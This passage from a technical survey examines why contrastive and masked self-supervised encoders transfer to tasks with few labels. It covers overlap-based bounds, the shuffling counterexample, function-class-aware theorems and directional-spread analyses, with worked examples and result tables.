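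where x₁ and x₁⁺ are two independent visible parts with the same target. The loss is therefore at least $1-\mathbb E[h(x_1)^{\top}h(x_1^+)]$. If training reduces it to 0.2, outputs for such pairs have an average similarity of at least 0.8. In the full theorem, an extra term accounts for how well the decoder can reproduce its inputs. The result concerns the decoder's outputs, and it carries over to the encoder only if the decoder does not distort distances too much.

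Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)*, extended this analysis to classification error. In their experiments on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, a linear probe reached 61.2% accuracy when the network was pretrained with masking and 17.4% when it was pretrained to reproduce the whole image. Hiding more patches links images of the same class more closely by removing details that distinguish them, but hiding too many makes the class unrecognisable. For a simplified model with two classes that share some patches, Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound is best when more than half, but not all, of the patches are hidden.

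They then estimated the trade-off on 2,000 photographs. Because two real patches are never identical, they first replaced each patch with the nearest entry in a learned list of typical patches, and counted two hidden parts as overlapping when they shared entries. The estimated bound was lowest with about 80% of the patches hidden, close to the 75% that works best in practice. This agreement supports the account, but the position of the minimum depends on the constants in the bound and on how finely the list divides the patches.

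Contrastive training needs negatives because an encoder that maps every input to the same point aligns all pairs perfectly. Masked prediction rules out that solution, since a constant representation cannot predict varied targets, but it still allows a milder collapse. Suppose each image consists of one patch repeated many times, and no two images use the same patch. An encoder could map image i to a single number $Q_i$, and a flexible decoder could look up the right patch from that number. The prediction would be perfect, but a linear probe would have only one useful coordinate. In training on ImageNet-100, the effective number of directions the representations used did shrink.

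Zhang, Zhou and colleagues countered this by adding the second term of the spectral loss, which pushes the similarity of unrelated inputs towards zero. With a weight of 0.01 on this term, the accuracy of the linear probe on ImageNet-100 rose from 61.2% to 67.5%, but a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 45.1%. On the full ImageNet, the smaller weight raised it from 55.4% to 58.5%. When they retrained the whole network on all the labels, accuracy rose only from 82.9% to 83.0%. The extra term seems to affect how easily a linear classifier can read the class from the frozen representation, more than what the network can eventually learn. Lee and colleagues' version without negative examples prevents collapse by requiring the coordinates to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, and its best solution again consists of the leading directions in which the two views vary together.

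## When the guarantees say nothing: the 2022 counterexample

The overlap theories bound the classification error using the augmentations, the labels and the value of the contrastive loss. They treat the network only as a class of functions rich enough to reach a low loss. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed that such a *transfer bound*, which limits the downstream error in terms of the pretext loss, can be worthless even when contrastive learning works well. Saunshi and Arora worked on both this paper and the 2019 theorem, so the paper partly criticizes their own approach.

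### Fifty coordinates, ten of them useful

In the paper's main example, each input is a list of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and every list is equally likely. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten numbers. The method makes a view by multiplying the last forty numbers by the same random factor between 0 and 1 and leaving the first ten unchanged. This augmentation looks ideal because it changes only numbers that don't affect the label.

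Saunshi and colleagues trained encoders with 20 output coordinates on 50,000 such inputs and fitted a linear classifier to each encoder. They compared these encoders with two they built by hand. The figures for trained encoders are averages over ten runs.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
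| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two constructed encoders can have the same loss because shrinking a number never changes its sign. An encoder can therefore recover all 50 original numbers from any view by taking signs. Suppose one encoder does this and computes its output from numbers 1 to 10. A second encoder that does the same with numbers 11 to 20 has the same loss, since both blocks consist of independent random signs. But numbers 11 to 20 are unrelated to the label, so a classifier on the second encoder can only guess.

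A linear map cannot compute the sign of a number. If it gives any weight to the last forty numbers, the random factor changes its output, and its outputs for the two views of an input move apart. The best linear map therefore relies on the first ten numbers. Its loss is higher as a result, because it can't separate inputs that differ only in the other forty.

The two-layer networks lie in between, since they can approximate the sign function. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised their accuracy by 15 points but changed the loss by no more than 0.001. So accuracy depends on the training procedure as well as the loss and the architecture.

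### Shuffling the representations

The example is a case of a general result. Suppose that there are N equally likely inputs and that no view can come from two different inputs. Saunshi and colleagues call such augmentations *disjoint*. Take any encoder f, and let $g_i$ be its average representation over all views of input i. The two views and the negative are independent once their source inputs are fixed, so Jensen's inequality gives

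$$L_{un}(f)\;\ge\;\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(g_i^{\top}(g_i-g_j)\big).$$

This is the averaging step of the 2019 proof, with every input as its own class. The right-hand side is the loss of another encoder, which sends all views of an input to the same vector:

$$\hat f(x)=g_i\quad\text{for every view }x\text{ of input }i\qquad\textbf{(disjoint views)}$$

The definition requires disjoint views, because a view that two inputs shared would need two representations at once.

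The sum weights all pairs of inputs equally, so reassigning the vectors $g_1,\dots,g_N$ among the inputs doesn't change the loss. Suppose two cats have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two dogs have (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first coordinate separates the classes. If the second cat and the second dog swap vectors, the contrastive loss stays the same, but the cats now lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the dogs at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The theorem uses linear classifiers without a constant term, which give opposite answers to opposite points. Any such classifier therefore gets exactly one cat and one dog right, for an accuracy of 50%.

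With more inputs, a counting argument shows that most shuffles do damage. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, half of them cats, and the representation has 20 coordinates. There are about 2⁹⁹⁵ ways to assign the labels to the vectors. Linear classifiers in 20 dimensions can produce at most about 2¹³⁸ patterns of answers, and each pattern reaches 75% accuracy on at most 2⁸¹¹ labellings. So some linear classifier reaches 75% accuracy on at most about 2⁹⁴⁹ labellings, which is fewer than one in 10¹³.

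In general, if d is the number of coordinates, some encoder with a loss no higher than that of f has an error of at least

$$\frac12-\sqrt{\frac{\ln2}{2}\cdot\frac{d\log_2N+\log_2(eN/2)+2}{N}}.$$

With the example's 2⁵⁰ inputs and 20 coordinates, this limits accuracy to at most 50.0001%. If ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs were the whole population, a representation with 2,048 coordinates would be limited to 61% on a balanced two-way task. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 1,024 coordinates, the limit is 83%, so the result is weak when the representation is large compared with the number of inputs.

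This rules out any useful transfer bound that depends only on the loss, the data, the augmentations and d. Such a bound should not get tighter as the loss rises. It must hold for the shuffled encoder, whose error is close to ½, and f has at least as high a loss, so the bound for f must also be close to ½. Wang and colleagues had already found one useless encoder with a very low loss, the random scatter over the sphere. The shuffling argument shows that every encoder has a useless counterpart whose loss is no higher than its own.

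The result requires disjoint views, equally likely inputs, two classes of equal size, and d no larger than a constant times N/log N. Saunshi and colleagues consider the equal probabilities and balanced classes technical conditions that one could probably relax.

Practical methods also force every representation to have length 1, and averaging different vectors of length 1 gives a shorter vector. For this case the proof skips the averaging and shuffles representations between inputs. Every view of input i receives the representation that one other input j had under the same crop and colour change. This works if the method draws crops and colour changes in the same way for all inputs, and if different crops or colour changes always produce different views of an input.

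### Naming the source image

The result matters for real images only if their views hardly overlap. To test this, Saunshi and colleagues took the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class and trained a ResNet-18 to identify which image a view came from. They created the views with SimCLR-style random crops, flips, colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. On new views of the same images, the network identified the right image more than 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.02% for random guessing. This held on average across all ten classes, and also without crops or flips.

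A better network could only make fewer errors, so at most 0.5% of these views are truly ambiguous. But the test leaves three gaps. First, it covers only 5,000 training images, among which HaoChen and colleagues already expected almost no links, and it can't examine their larger graph of all possible images. Second, its crops kept at least 30% of the picture, while the most accurate setting in Zhang and colleagues' crop experiment allowed crops as small as 8%, which reveal less about their source. Third, even if only 0.5% of views are ambiguous, they could still link all the images of a class.

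Overlap this rare nevertheless weakens the spectral theorem. If the best possible naming error is q, Saunshi and colleagues proved that the gap in its denominator satisfies

$$1-\gamma_{d+1}\;\le\;\frac{2q}{1-d/N}.$$

For q = 0.005 and a small d, the gap $1-\gamma_{d+1}$ is at most about 0.01. The bound on a probe's mean squared error is $P(y\ne y^+)/\big(2(1-\gamma_{d+1})\big)$, so the bound stays below 0.05 only if at most one positive pair in a thousand crosses between classes.

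### Hash pixels and erased labels

In another experiment, Saunshi and colleagues forced the views of different images to be disjoint. They replaced 16 pixels of each view with a 128-bit code computed from the source image. Every view of an image has the same code, and in practice each image's code is unique. The code barely changes how an image looks, but a network that detects it can match views without using the other pixels.

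They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with these pixels: ResNet-18, which is convolutional, the vision transformer (ViT), and MLP-Mixer, which replaces the transformer's attention with fully connected layers. ViT and MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than ResNet-18, but a linear classifier on their representations did little better than guessing. ResNet-18 classified about as well as it did without the code, although its loss was far from the minimum. All losses were measured on unseen images, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, which presumably makes it hard to single out 16 particular pixels.

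The ResNet result shows that contrastive learning can succeed without any overlap. Architecture can matter even without the code, because the three architectures behaved alike with the full set of alterations but differed when Saunshi and colleagues removed the crops, and also when they removed both crops and flips.

They also looked for a bad encoder under the full set of alterations. During training they subtracted from each representation the average representation of its class, and computed the contrastive loss on the result. This makes every class average zero, so a linear classifier fitted by least squares or logistic regression cannot use the representations to tell the classes apart. With a slightly modified ResNet, the procedure produced representations with a small contrastive loss and poor accuracy. Because it uses the labels to remove the differences between class averages, the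 result does not suggest that ordinary training would find such an encoder, but it does show that a low loss under standard alterations does not rule one out.

### News articles

The same problem appears in text. Saunshi and colleagues trained three encoders from scratch on AG News, a collection of articles in four categories. The encoders were a *bag of words* (an average of learned word vectors), a recurrent network, and a small transformer. The bag of words reached about 90% accuracy with every augmentation, although its contrastive loss was somewhat higher than the others'.

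- When the views dropped a random 30% of the words, the bag of words and the recurrent network did well. The transformer reached a very low loss but failed at classification.
- Shuffling the remaining words helped the transformer without closing the gap.
- When each view was either the left or the right half of the article, only the bag of words did well.
- Adding the full article as a third possible view made both other networks succeed.

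Overlap does not easily explain the last result, since a full article is less likely than a half to coincide with a view of another article. The networks trained on halves had never encountered the full articles that the classifier sees, but this change in input does not explain the result either, because averaging the representations over the training views gave nearly the same accuracies.

Saunshi and colleagues also trained encoders with two output coordinates so that they could plot the representations. The transformer gave all views of an article almost the same representation, but it spread each of the four categories over the circle in the same way. The shuffling argument predicts this for an encoder that aligns views without regard to class. Unexpectedly, when the views were halves of an article, the recurrent network did almost as well as the bag of words with two coordinates, but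 poorly with 128.

Tosh and colleagues also form positive pairs by splitting an article into halves. Their topic theorem ignores word order. The encoder that never failed here is the bag of words, which can't represent word order.

### A bound that includes the function class

Saunshi and colleagues then proved a bound that takes the encoder into account. They consider encoders of the form $f(x)=W^{\top}\phi(x)$, where φ is a fixed list of features and training chooses only the matrix W. For any direction in the space of features, we can ask what share of its mean square comes from the augmentation. The share is 0 if all views of an input agree in that direction, and 1 if the feature averages to zero over the views of every input. Let $\lambda_1\le\lambda_2\le\dots$ be these shares along the principal directions, in increasing order. For every $d'\le d$, the classification error is at most

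$$\frac{4\min_g\big(2\Delta(g)+\sqrt{L_{reg}(g)}\big)}{\lambda_{d'+1}}+\frac{2d'\,\varepsilon}{(1-\lambda_{d'})(\lambda_{d+1}-\lambda_{d'})^2}.$$

Here g is any rule that assigns a label to each view, Δ(g) is how often its label differs from the true label of the source, and $L_{reg}(g)$ is the squared error of the best linear prediction of g from the features. The excess loss ε is the gap between the loss of f and that of the best encoder of the same form, rather than the best encoder of any form.

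If φ can represent every function of a view, the λ's equal 1 minus the eigenvalues of the augmentation graph, and the result reduces to the 2021 spectral theorem. In that case, when different inputs share no views, the first N λ's are zero, one for each input, and the bound is infinite. If φ is restricted, λ's are zero only for directions that the encoder can express and the augmentation does not change.

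On the hypercube, let φ(x) = x. The ten useful coordinates don't change, so their λ is 0. The random factor has a mean square of ⅓ and a squared mean of ¼, so the other forty coordinates have

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1/4}{1/3}=\frac14.$$

If the label is the first coordinate, a linear function reproduces it exactly and the first term vanishes. For a representation with at least ten coordinates, setting d′ = 10 gives a bound of 320ε. The best linear encoder therefore has zero error, which no bound that ignores the function class could prove.

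The labels in the table were harder. The sign of a weighted sum of ten numbers is not a linear function of them, and the best linear prediction leaves roughly a third of its variance unexplained. The first term is then about 9, too large to guarantee anything, even though the linear encoder reached 99.5%. So the theorem explains why linear encoders ignore the irrelevant coordinates, but it gives a useful guarantee only for the simplest labels.

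### Clusters that a network can mark out

*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) extended the idea to nonlinear networks. HaoChen's spectral theorem needed at least as many output coordinates as the graph has clusters, and when no two inputs share a view, every input is its own cluster. The new theorem counts only clusters that the network can *implement*, meaning that some function in its class equals 1 on the cluster and 0 on all other data. Such a cluster may consist of many disconnected pieces, as long as no function in the class can separate them.

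To state this precisely, let g be any function that a linear classifier can compute from an encoder in the class. Within each cluster, compare how much g differs between the two members of a positive pair with how much it differs between two random members. The ratio of the average squared differences has to be at least β for every such g. If at most a share α of positive pairs cross between clusters, and the representation has exactly one coordinate per cluster, a linear probe has a squared error of at most

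$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{max}}{P_{min}-\alpha},$$

where $P_{max}$ and $P_{min}$ are the probabilities of the largest and the smallest cluster. For ten equal clusters with α = 0.005 and β = 0.2, the bound is 0.026.

The paper works out several cases:

- **Linear maps.** In a version of the hypercube in which every irrelevant coordinate has its own random factor, the best linear encoder needs only ten coordinates to predict any one of the ten useful numbers perfectly. If the encoder can be any function, some minimiser of the loss fails unless the representation has more than 2⁴⁹ coordinates.
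- **ReLU networks.** One layer of units that output zero for negative inputs can handle any label that depends on the ten useful numbers, but needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coordinates.
- **Smooth functions.** If the encoder's output can change only slowly with its input, it has to give nearby inputs similar representations even if no positive pair links them. With ten groups and ten classes, the bound falls to 0.1 only if the gaps between the groups are about 200 times their width.
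- **Convolutional networks.** Suppose that a short patch determines the label and can appear anywhere in the input. With 1,000 positions and a patch of five signs, a convolutional network needs 32 coordinates, while a fully connected one can fail with anything below 16,000.

A representation with fewer coordinates generally requires fewer labels, because the term for labelled examples in HaoChen and Ma's final theorem depends on the size of the representation and the probe.

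A test of the assumptions on CIFAR-10 used encoders trained with m output coordinates. The test rescaled these coordinates to be uncorrelated with equal mean squares, then measured the remaining distance between positive pairs. A small distance means the network can divide the data m ways while separating few positive pairs.

| Output coordinates (m) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | ViT |
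|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

HaoChen and Ma read the rise as a sign that these networks can't divide the data into hundreds of well-separated clusters. But the measure would rise with m even for an unrestricted encoder, because dropping the worst coordinate lowers the average over the rest. The differences between networks are better evidence that the architecture matters.

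The naming test is also hard to reconcile with this reading. A ResNet-18 divided one class into 5,000 groups, one per image, and new views of an image almost always stayed in that image's group. It learned this from the image numbers, and only for its training images. The limit that HaoChen and Ma measured may therefore come less from what a ResNet can represent than from what contrastive training finds within 200 passes through the data. Their theorem assumes an exact minimiser, and they list the influence of the optimiser as an open question. They also note that a representation with more coordinates than implementable clusters can pick up wrong features and miss the right ones.

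*Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) moves further from the overlap assumption, arguing that views of different inputs have an exponentially small probability of meaningfully overlapping. It assumes instead that the average representations of the inputs in a class differ by at most a fixed multiple of the spread among a single input's views. Pulling each input's views together then also pulls the class together. In this account, training tends to produce whichever grouping is geometrically easiest to learn, which may not match the labels.

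*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) studies when an encoder recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, up to a rotation or reflection. If the sampled data do not meet a diversity condition, the contrastive loss alone does not determine whether the encoder recovers them. In the paper's experiments, adding data did not help, and recovery required structural constraints on the encoder.

### Do rare overlaps escape the objection?

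The shuffling argument requires that no view ever have two possible sources, so it doesn't formally apply when chains of rare overlaps connect the pictures. Suppose that each of the four cat and dog pictures has a weight of 0.001 with the other picture of its class and 0.00005 with each picture of the other class. A positive pair then combines views of two different pictures only about once in a thousand draws. The class vector has an eigenvalue of 0.9998, and the vectors for single pictures have an eigenvalue of 0.9979. Because the class vector's eigenvalue is larger, an exact minimiser with two coordinates still keeps the class, and one label per class is enough.

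But this encoder's loss is barely lower than that of a useless one. The lowest spectral loss for a given choice of eigenvectors is minus the sum of their squared eigenvalues, which is −1.9996 for the encoder that keeps the class. An encoder that instead keeps the vector (1, −1, 1, −1) gives each cat the same representation as one of the dogs, so a linear classifier is right half the time. Its loss is −1.9958, only 0.2% worse. Saunshi and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the spectral theorem. When the naming error q is small, the theorem guarantees nothing unless an encoder's loss is within about q² of the minimum.

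The chain bound of Zhang and colleagues has a related weakness, because it needs even the rare linking pairs to be aligned. If one pair in a thousand lies at opposite ends of the sphere and all others coincide, the average squared distance is only 0.004, so aligning those rare pairs would barely lower the loss. Rare overlaps can carry class information, but an encoder that uses it does so mostly because of its architecture and training procedure.

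The naming test also changes the meaning of the links that Zhang and colleagues counted on CIFAR-10, which rest on similar views rather than identical ones. A network trained to tell such views apart could probably do so for nearly all of them, so the links depend partly on which pictures the researchers' pretrained network represents as similar.

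## Which tasks need few labels: tests on trained encoders

Saunshi and colleagues showed in 2022 that useful and useless encoders can both have a low contrastive loss, so a theory of few-label learning needs other information about the encoder. Achleshwar Luthra, Tomer Galanti and their co-authors at Texas A&M University measure how each class's representations in a trained encoder spread around their average, and derive from this how many labels a task needs.

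### A supervised loss close to the contrastive loss

The series begins with a comparison of losses. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, took a common contrastive loss, in which the negatives for a photograph are the views of all other photographs. They compared it with a version that uses labels to leave out negatives of the same class. In both versions, a positive pair still consists of two views of one photograph. With C classes of equal size, every encoder f satisfies

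$$L_{neg}(f)\;\le\;L_{con}(f)\;\le\;L_{neg}(f)+\log\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big),$$

where $L_{con}$ is the ordinary loss and $L_{neg}$ the version without same-class negatives.

The two losses differ only in the sum over negatives. As in the Monte Carlo argument, each term lies between 1/e and e. Negatives from the same class make up at most a share 1/C of the data, so they add at most e/C to the average, while the others add at least (C − 1)/(Ce). Including same-class negatives therefore increases the sum by a fraction of at most e²/(C − 1). The gap between the losses is then at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)), which is 0.60 for ten classes, 0.07 for a hundred and 0.007 for a thousand. The theorem does not need CI and assumes nothing about the network or the alterations.

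The theorem bounding the difference between $L_{con}$ and $L_{neg}$ holds for every way of sorting the photographs into C equal groups, including a random one, and one encoder cannot serve all of these labellings. Luthra and colleagues proved that $L_{neg}$ is lowest when each class sits at a single point and all the points are equally far apart, which is possible for only one labelling at a time. With 100 classes and 128 coordinates, $L_{neg}$ is 0.014 lower for this arrangement than for an encoder that scatters images over the sphere regardless of class, while $L_{con}$ is 0.003 lower for the scatter. Both differences are far smaller than the 0.07 by which the theorem allows the losses to differ, so the theorem constrains the encoder very little. Luthra and colleagues list as a limitation that two losses can be close in value and still have very different minimisers.

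They trained SimCLR with $L_{con}$ on several image datasets. The gap between $L_{con}$ and $L_{neg}$ shrank as they trained on more classes, and it always stayed within the theorem's limit. Encoders trained on $L_{con}$ also reached $L_{neg}$ values close to those of encoders trained directly on $L_{neg}$. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of a nearest-centroid classifier and a linear probe with 100 labels per class.

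| Training loss and classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{con}$, nearest centroid | 85.3 | 57.3 | 69.0 |
| $L_{con}$, linear probe | 86.3 | 61.7 | 72.9 |
| $L_{neg}$, nearest centroid | 95.7 | 70.8 | 79.8 |
| $L_{neg}$, linear probe | 95.6 | 73.7 | 81.3 |

Removing same-class negatives raises accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The theorem's bound on the loss gap is one-eighth as large for CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, as for CIFAR-10, with its ten, but the accuracy gain is larger on CIFAR-100. The closeness of the losses therefore does not explain how well the unsupervised encoder classifies.

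### Spread along the line between two classes

The same paper contains a second idea that has proved more useful. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the average representations of two classes, d the distance between them, and u the vector of length 1 that points from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_j$. If $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix of class i, its *directional spread* and the *total spread* of the pair are

$$\tilde V_{ij}=\frac{u^{\top}\Sigma_i\,u}{d^2},\qquad V_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_i+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_j}{d^2}.$$

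The first counts only the variation along the line joining the two means. The second adds up the variation in every direction.

Suppose we know both means exactly and assign each input to the closer one. An input from class i goes wrong only if it strays more than d/2 from its mean in the direction of u. However far it moves at right angles to u, its distances to the two means change equally, so the answer stays the same. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a variable with a given variance can exceed its average by a given amount, the error is at most

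$$\frac{\tilde V_{ij}}{\tilde V_{ij}+\tfrac14},$$

which is never more than 4 times the directional spread. A directional spread of 0.02 limits the error to 7.4%. If the variation is Gaussian, the true error is only about 0.02%. But Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that no bound based only on the variance can replace the 4 by a smaller number. The worst case is a class with 7.4% of its points exactly halfway to the other mean and the rest in a clump slightly behind their own mean.

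With few labels, the classifier has to estimate the means, and total spread matters again. For example, two Gaussian classes in 1,000 dimensions might have means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. A typical point lies 6.3 from its own mean, more than three times the distance between the means. But the directional spread is only 0.01, and with exact means the classifier almost never errs. When the means are estimated from a few labelled examples, the estimated line between them tilts in random directions, and variation along those directions affects the classifier's decisions. The error is about 19% with one label per class, 2% with five and 0.001% with fifty. Total spread therefore affects how many labels the classifier needs, while directional spread limits the accuracy it can reach with many labels.

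The first version of the bound, in the 2025 paper, has this form. For two classes and at least ten labels per class, the error of the nearest-centroid classifier is at most

$$14\,\tilde V+\frac{28.5}{m}\,V',$$

where $\tilde V$ and $V'$ are averages over the two classes, and $V'$ uses the variance of one class at a time. A linear probe that makes the fewest possible errors does at least as well. In the Gaussian example, the bound is 0.14 + 285/m, which falls below 50% only at about 800 labels per class. The 2026 theorem lowers the 14 to the optimal 4, but its corrections for small m include a term proportional to V²/m, so it also gives no useful guarantee in this example until m is in the thousands. Real encoders have to have far less total spread than this example for either formula to say anything about five or ten labels.

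### The same pattern across training methods

Luthra and colleagues tracked both kinds of spread while training encoders from scratch on mini-ImageNet with four methods: SimCLR, a masked autoencoder, DINOv2 and VICReg. VICReg uses no negatives and instead keeps the coordinates varied and uncorrelated. Averaged over pairs of classes, directional spread fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.12. Total spread fell only modestly and rose temporarily for some methods. This pattern does not depend on contrastive training, since it also appeared in the masked autoencoder, which never compares two views.

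They also tested frozen encoders that others had trained, including CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and I-JEPA, which predicts the representations of hidden patches. Each task was to distinguish two randomly chosen classes of mini-ImageNet. With a moderate number of labels, the new bound fell below 50%, the error rate of random guessing, and followed the measured error closely, while the earlier bound stayed above 50%. These tasks are easy, since most pairs of classes have little in common. The image-only encoders had also trained on ImageNet, which contains mini-ImageNet, so their unlabelled data included the downstream classes.

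One representation can serve several tasks if each task has its own direction. Suppose images vary independently in colour and shape, with two equally common values of each. Half of the red objects are squares and half are circles, and the representations of these two groups differ by the gap between the shape means. If the line joining the colour means is not perpendicular to the line joining the shape means, this difference adds spread along the colour line. Therefore, if directional spread is small, the two lines must be close to perpendicular. If the colour and shape gaps are equal, the cosine of the angle between the lines is at most $2\sqrt{\tilde V}$, which is 0.2 for a directional spread of 0.01.

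Luthra and colleagues tested this on artificial images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size. In an untrained ResNet-18, the lines for different properties overlapped substantially. During training, the typical cosine between them fell to nearly zero for all the properties at once.

### How much of a task an encoder keeps

Directional spread is a property of a trained encoder. To predict which tasks will have little of it, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, replaced the assumption that two views are independent given the label. They assume only that the views are independent given the *source sample* (the photograph both come from), which is true by construction.

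Let the label Y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let η(x) be its average given a view x, which is the probability of 1 minus the probability of −1. The encoder F has r coordinates. The *captured posterior energy* B is the average square of the part of η that a linear function of F(x) can reproduce. Rotating or rescaling the coordinates does not change B.

The remaining results assume that F is *whitened*, which means that its coordinates average zero, are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Then

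$$B=\big\|\,\mathbb E[Y\,F(X)]\,\big\|^2,$$

and the best linear probe has a mean squared error of 1 − B. B is therefore the share of the label's variance that the probe explains, from 0 for a task that the probe cannot predict at all to 1 for a perfect prediction.

The law that links B to directional spread follows from counting variance. The two class means lie at opposite points, each at distance $\sqrt B$ from the origin, so the squared distance between them is 4B. Along the line through them, the total variance is 1 because of whitening. The gap between the means accounts for B of this, which leaves 1 − B as the average variance within a class. Adding the directional spreads of the two classes gives

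$$\tilde V_{+}+\tilde V_{-}=\frac{2(1-B)}{4B}=\frac{1-B}{2B}.$$

For B = 0.95 the sum is 0.026. The total spread is (r − B)/(2B), which is 67 for r = 128 coordinates. Even a perfectly captured task has a total spread of (r − 1)/2, because whitening gives every other direction variance 1.

### What a few labels can guarantee

With m labelled examples per class, Luthra and colleagues proved that the expected error of the nearest-centroid classifier is at most

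$$1-B+\frac{r-B}{m}+\frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}.$$

The first term is the part of the label that the encoder does not capture. The second is the error from estimating the two means. It grows with the number of coordinates and has the same form as the k/n₂ rate of Lee and colleagues. The last term accounts for the chance that the estimated line points the wrong way.

For two coordinates, B = 0.95 and five labels per class, the terms are 0.05, 0.21 and 0.005, for a total of about 0.27. With fifty labels per class, the total is about 0.07. The table compares these totals with those for 128 coordinates and also gives the approximate error if the variation within each class is Gaussian.

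| Coordinates | Labels per class | Bound, B = 0.95 | Error with Gaussian classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.27 | between 0.01 and 0.02 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
| 128 | 5 | 25 | 0.40 |
| 128 | 50 | 2.6 | 0.20 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for 128 coordinates in both cases. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the bound would require about 2,500 labels per class. The bound is loose, but a nearest-centroid classifier with five labels would still do little better than guessing, because the 127 directions unrelated to the task have as much variance as the one that matters, and five examples are too few to average it out.

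Encoders that succeed with five labels must therefore give the stable, useful directions more weight, which strict whitening forbids. An appendix to the paper covers a milder training objective that only penalises deviations from whitening, with strength γ. At its optimum, direction j has variance $1+\lambda_j/\gamma$, where $\lambda_j$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well that direction agrees between two views of a photograph. Suppose the label depends on one direction with λ = 0.9, the other 127 have λ = 0.1, and γ = 0.1. The variances are then 10 and 2, and the total spread falls from 67 to 13. With Gaussian classes and five labels, the error drops from 40% to about 11%, although B is still 0.95.

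The alternative is to discard the less stable directions. Luthra and colleagues did this with CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained an encoder with a whitening loss, ordered its directions by stability without using labels, and kept the first r. The table gives their bound for telling men from women, with the best r for each number of labels.

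| Labels per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the error | 0.490 | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.190 | 0.161 |

Three earlier bounds, including those of the 2025 paper and the March 2026 paper, exceed 1 throughout this range, so this is a large improvement. But the first three entries match the formula with r = 1 and B ≈ 0.81. The guarantee exists because a single direction, found without labels, already separates men from women well. Choosing r this way also requires knowing B for each r, which Luthra and colleagues estimated from tens of thousands of labelled images. Someone with five labels could not compute the bound, so it can only explain a success after the fact.

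### Tasks that survive and tasks that training discards

Under the whitening objective, the best encoder with r coordinates keeps the r leading eigenvectors of the augmentation graph. These are the functions that agree best between two views, and B is the share of the label that lies in them. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an encoder trained on faces with altered colours, which might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour.

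Here is a made-up example of how this could happen. Suppose that smile, glasses and hair colour are independent, that each has two equally common values, and that an altered view shows the wrong value 5%, 10% and 30% of the time. If an attribute appears wrongly with probability q, its eigenvalue is (1 − 2q)², which gives 0.81 for the smile, 0.64 for the glasses and 0.16 for the hair colour. An encoder with two coordinates keeps the smile and the glasses. For hair colour, B is 0, so a linear probe does no better than chance, however many labels it has.

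Adding a third coordinate would not capture hair colour, which has only the fourth-largest eigenvalue. The third-largest, 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.52, corresponds to whether exactly one of smile and glasses is present. If the designer stops altering colours, so that views show the wrong hair colour only 2% of the time, the eigenvalue for hair colour rises to 0.92. Hair colour then takes the first coordinate and smile the second, so the two-coordinate encoder no longer captures glasses.

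The encoders kept much more of some of CelebA's 40 attributes than of others. B approached 1 at moderate r for the most recoverable attributes, but the average over all 40 stayed lower. Trained encoders captured more than randomly initialised ones at most values of r. For each r and m, attributes with higher B had lower few-shot error, and the measured error never exceeded the bound.

Other checks are less demanding than they appear. Luthra and colleagues used B on one half of the images to predict the directional spread on the other half, and the predictions matched the measurements over more than two orders of magnitude. But the law is a mathematical identity for any whitened encoder, so the agreement mainly shows that both quantities can be estimated reliably. They also compared the B of a whole representation with the B of its most stable directions. For encoders trained on CelebA, a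 close match was guaranteed because the selected directions spanned almost the entire space. The comparison is more informative for encoders trained on ImageNet, where the median difference was below 0.05. Even there, between 263 and 806 directions were selected, and with that many the few-shot bound gives no useful guarantee below about 500 labels per class.

Rotation is an example of an attribute that an encoder can lose, though the paper does not single one out. If a method rotates each view by its own random angle, one view contains no information about the other's angle. Rotation therefore has eigenvalue zero and is among the first things that training discards. Wang, Quercia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation*, measured how much of the variation in parameters such as angle and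 blur could be predicted from an encoder's features. They tested an existing method that reserves part of the representation for information about how the views differ. After training on rotations, its features explained 99% of the variation in angle but only 4% of the variation in blur. After training on colour changes, they explained 8% of the variation in angle.

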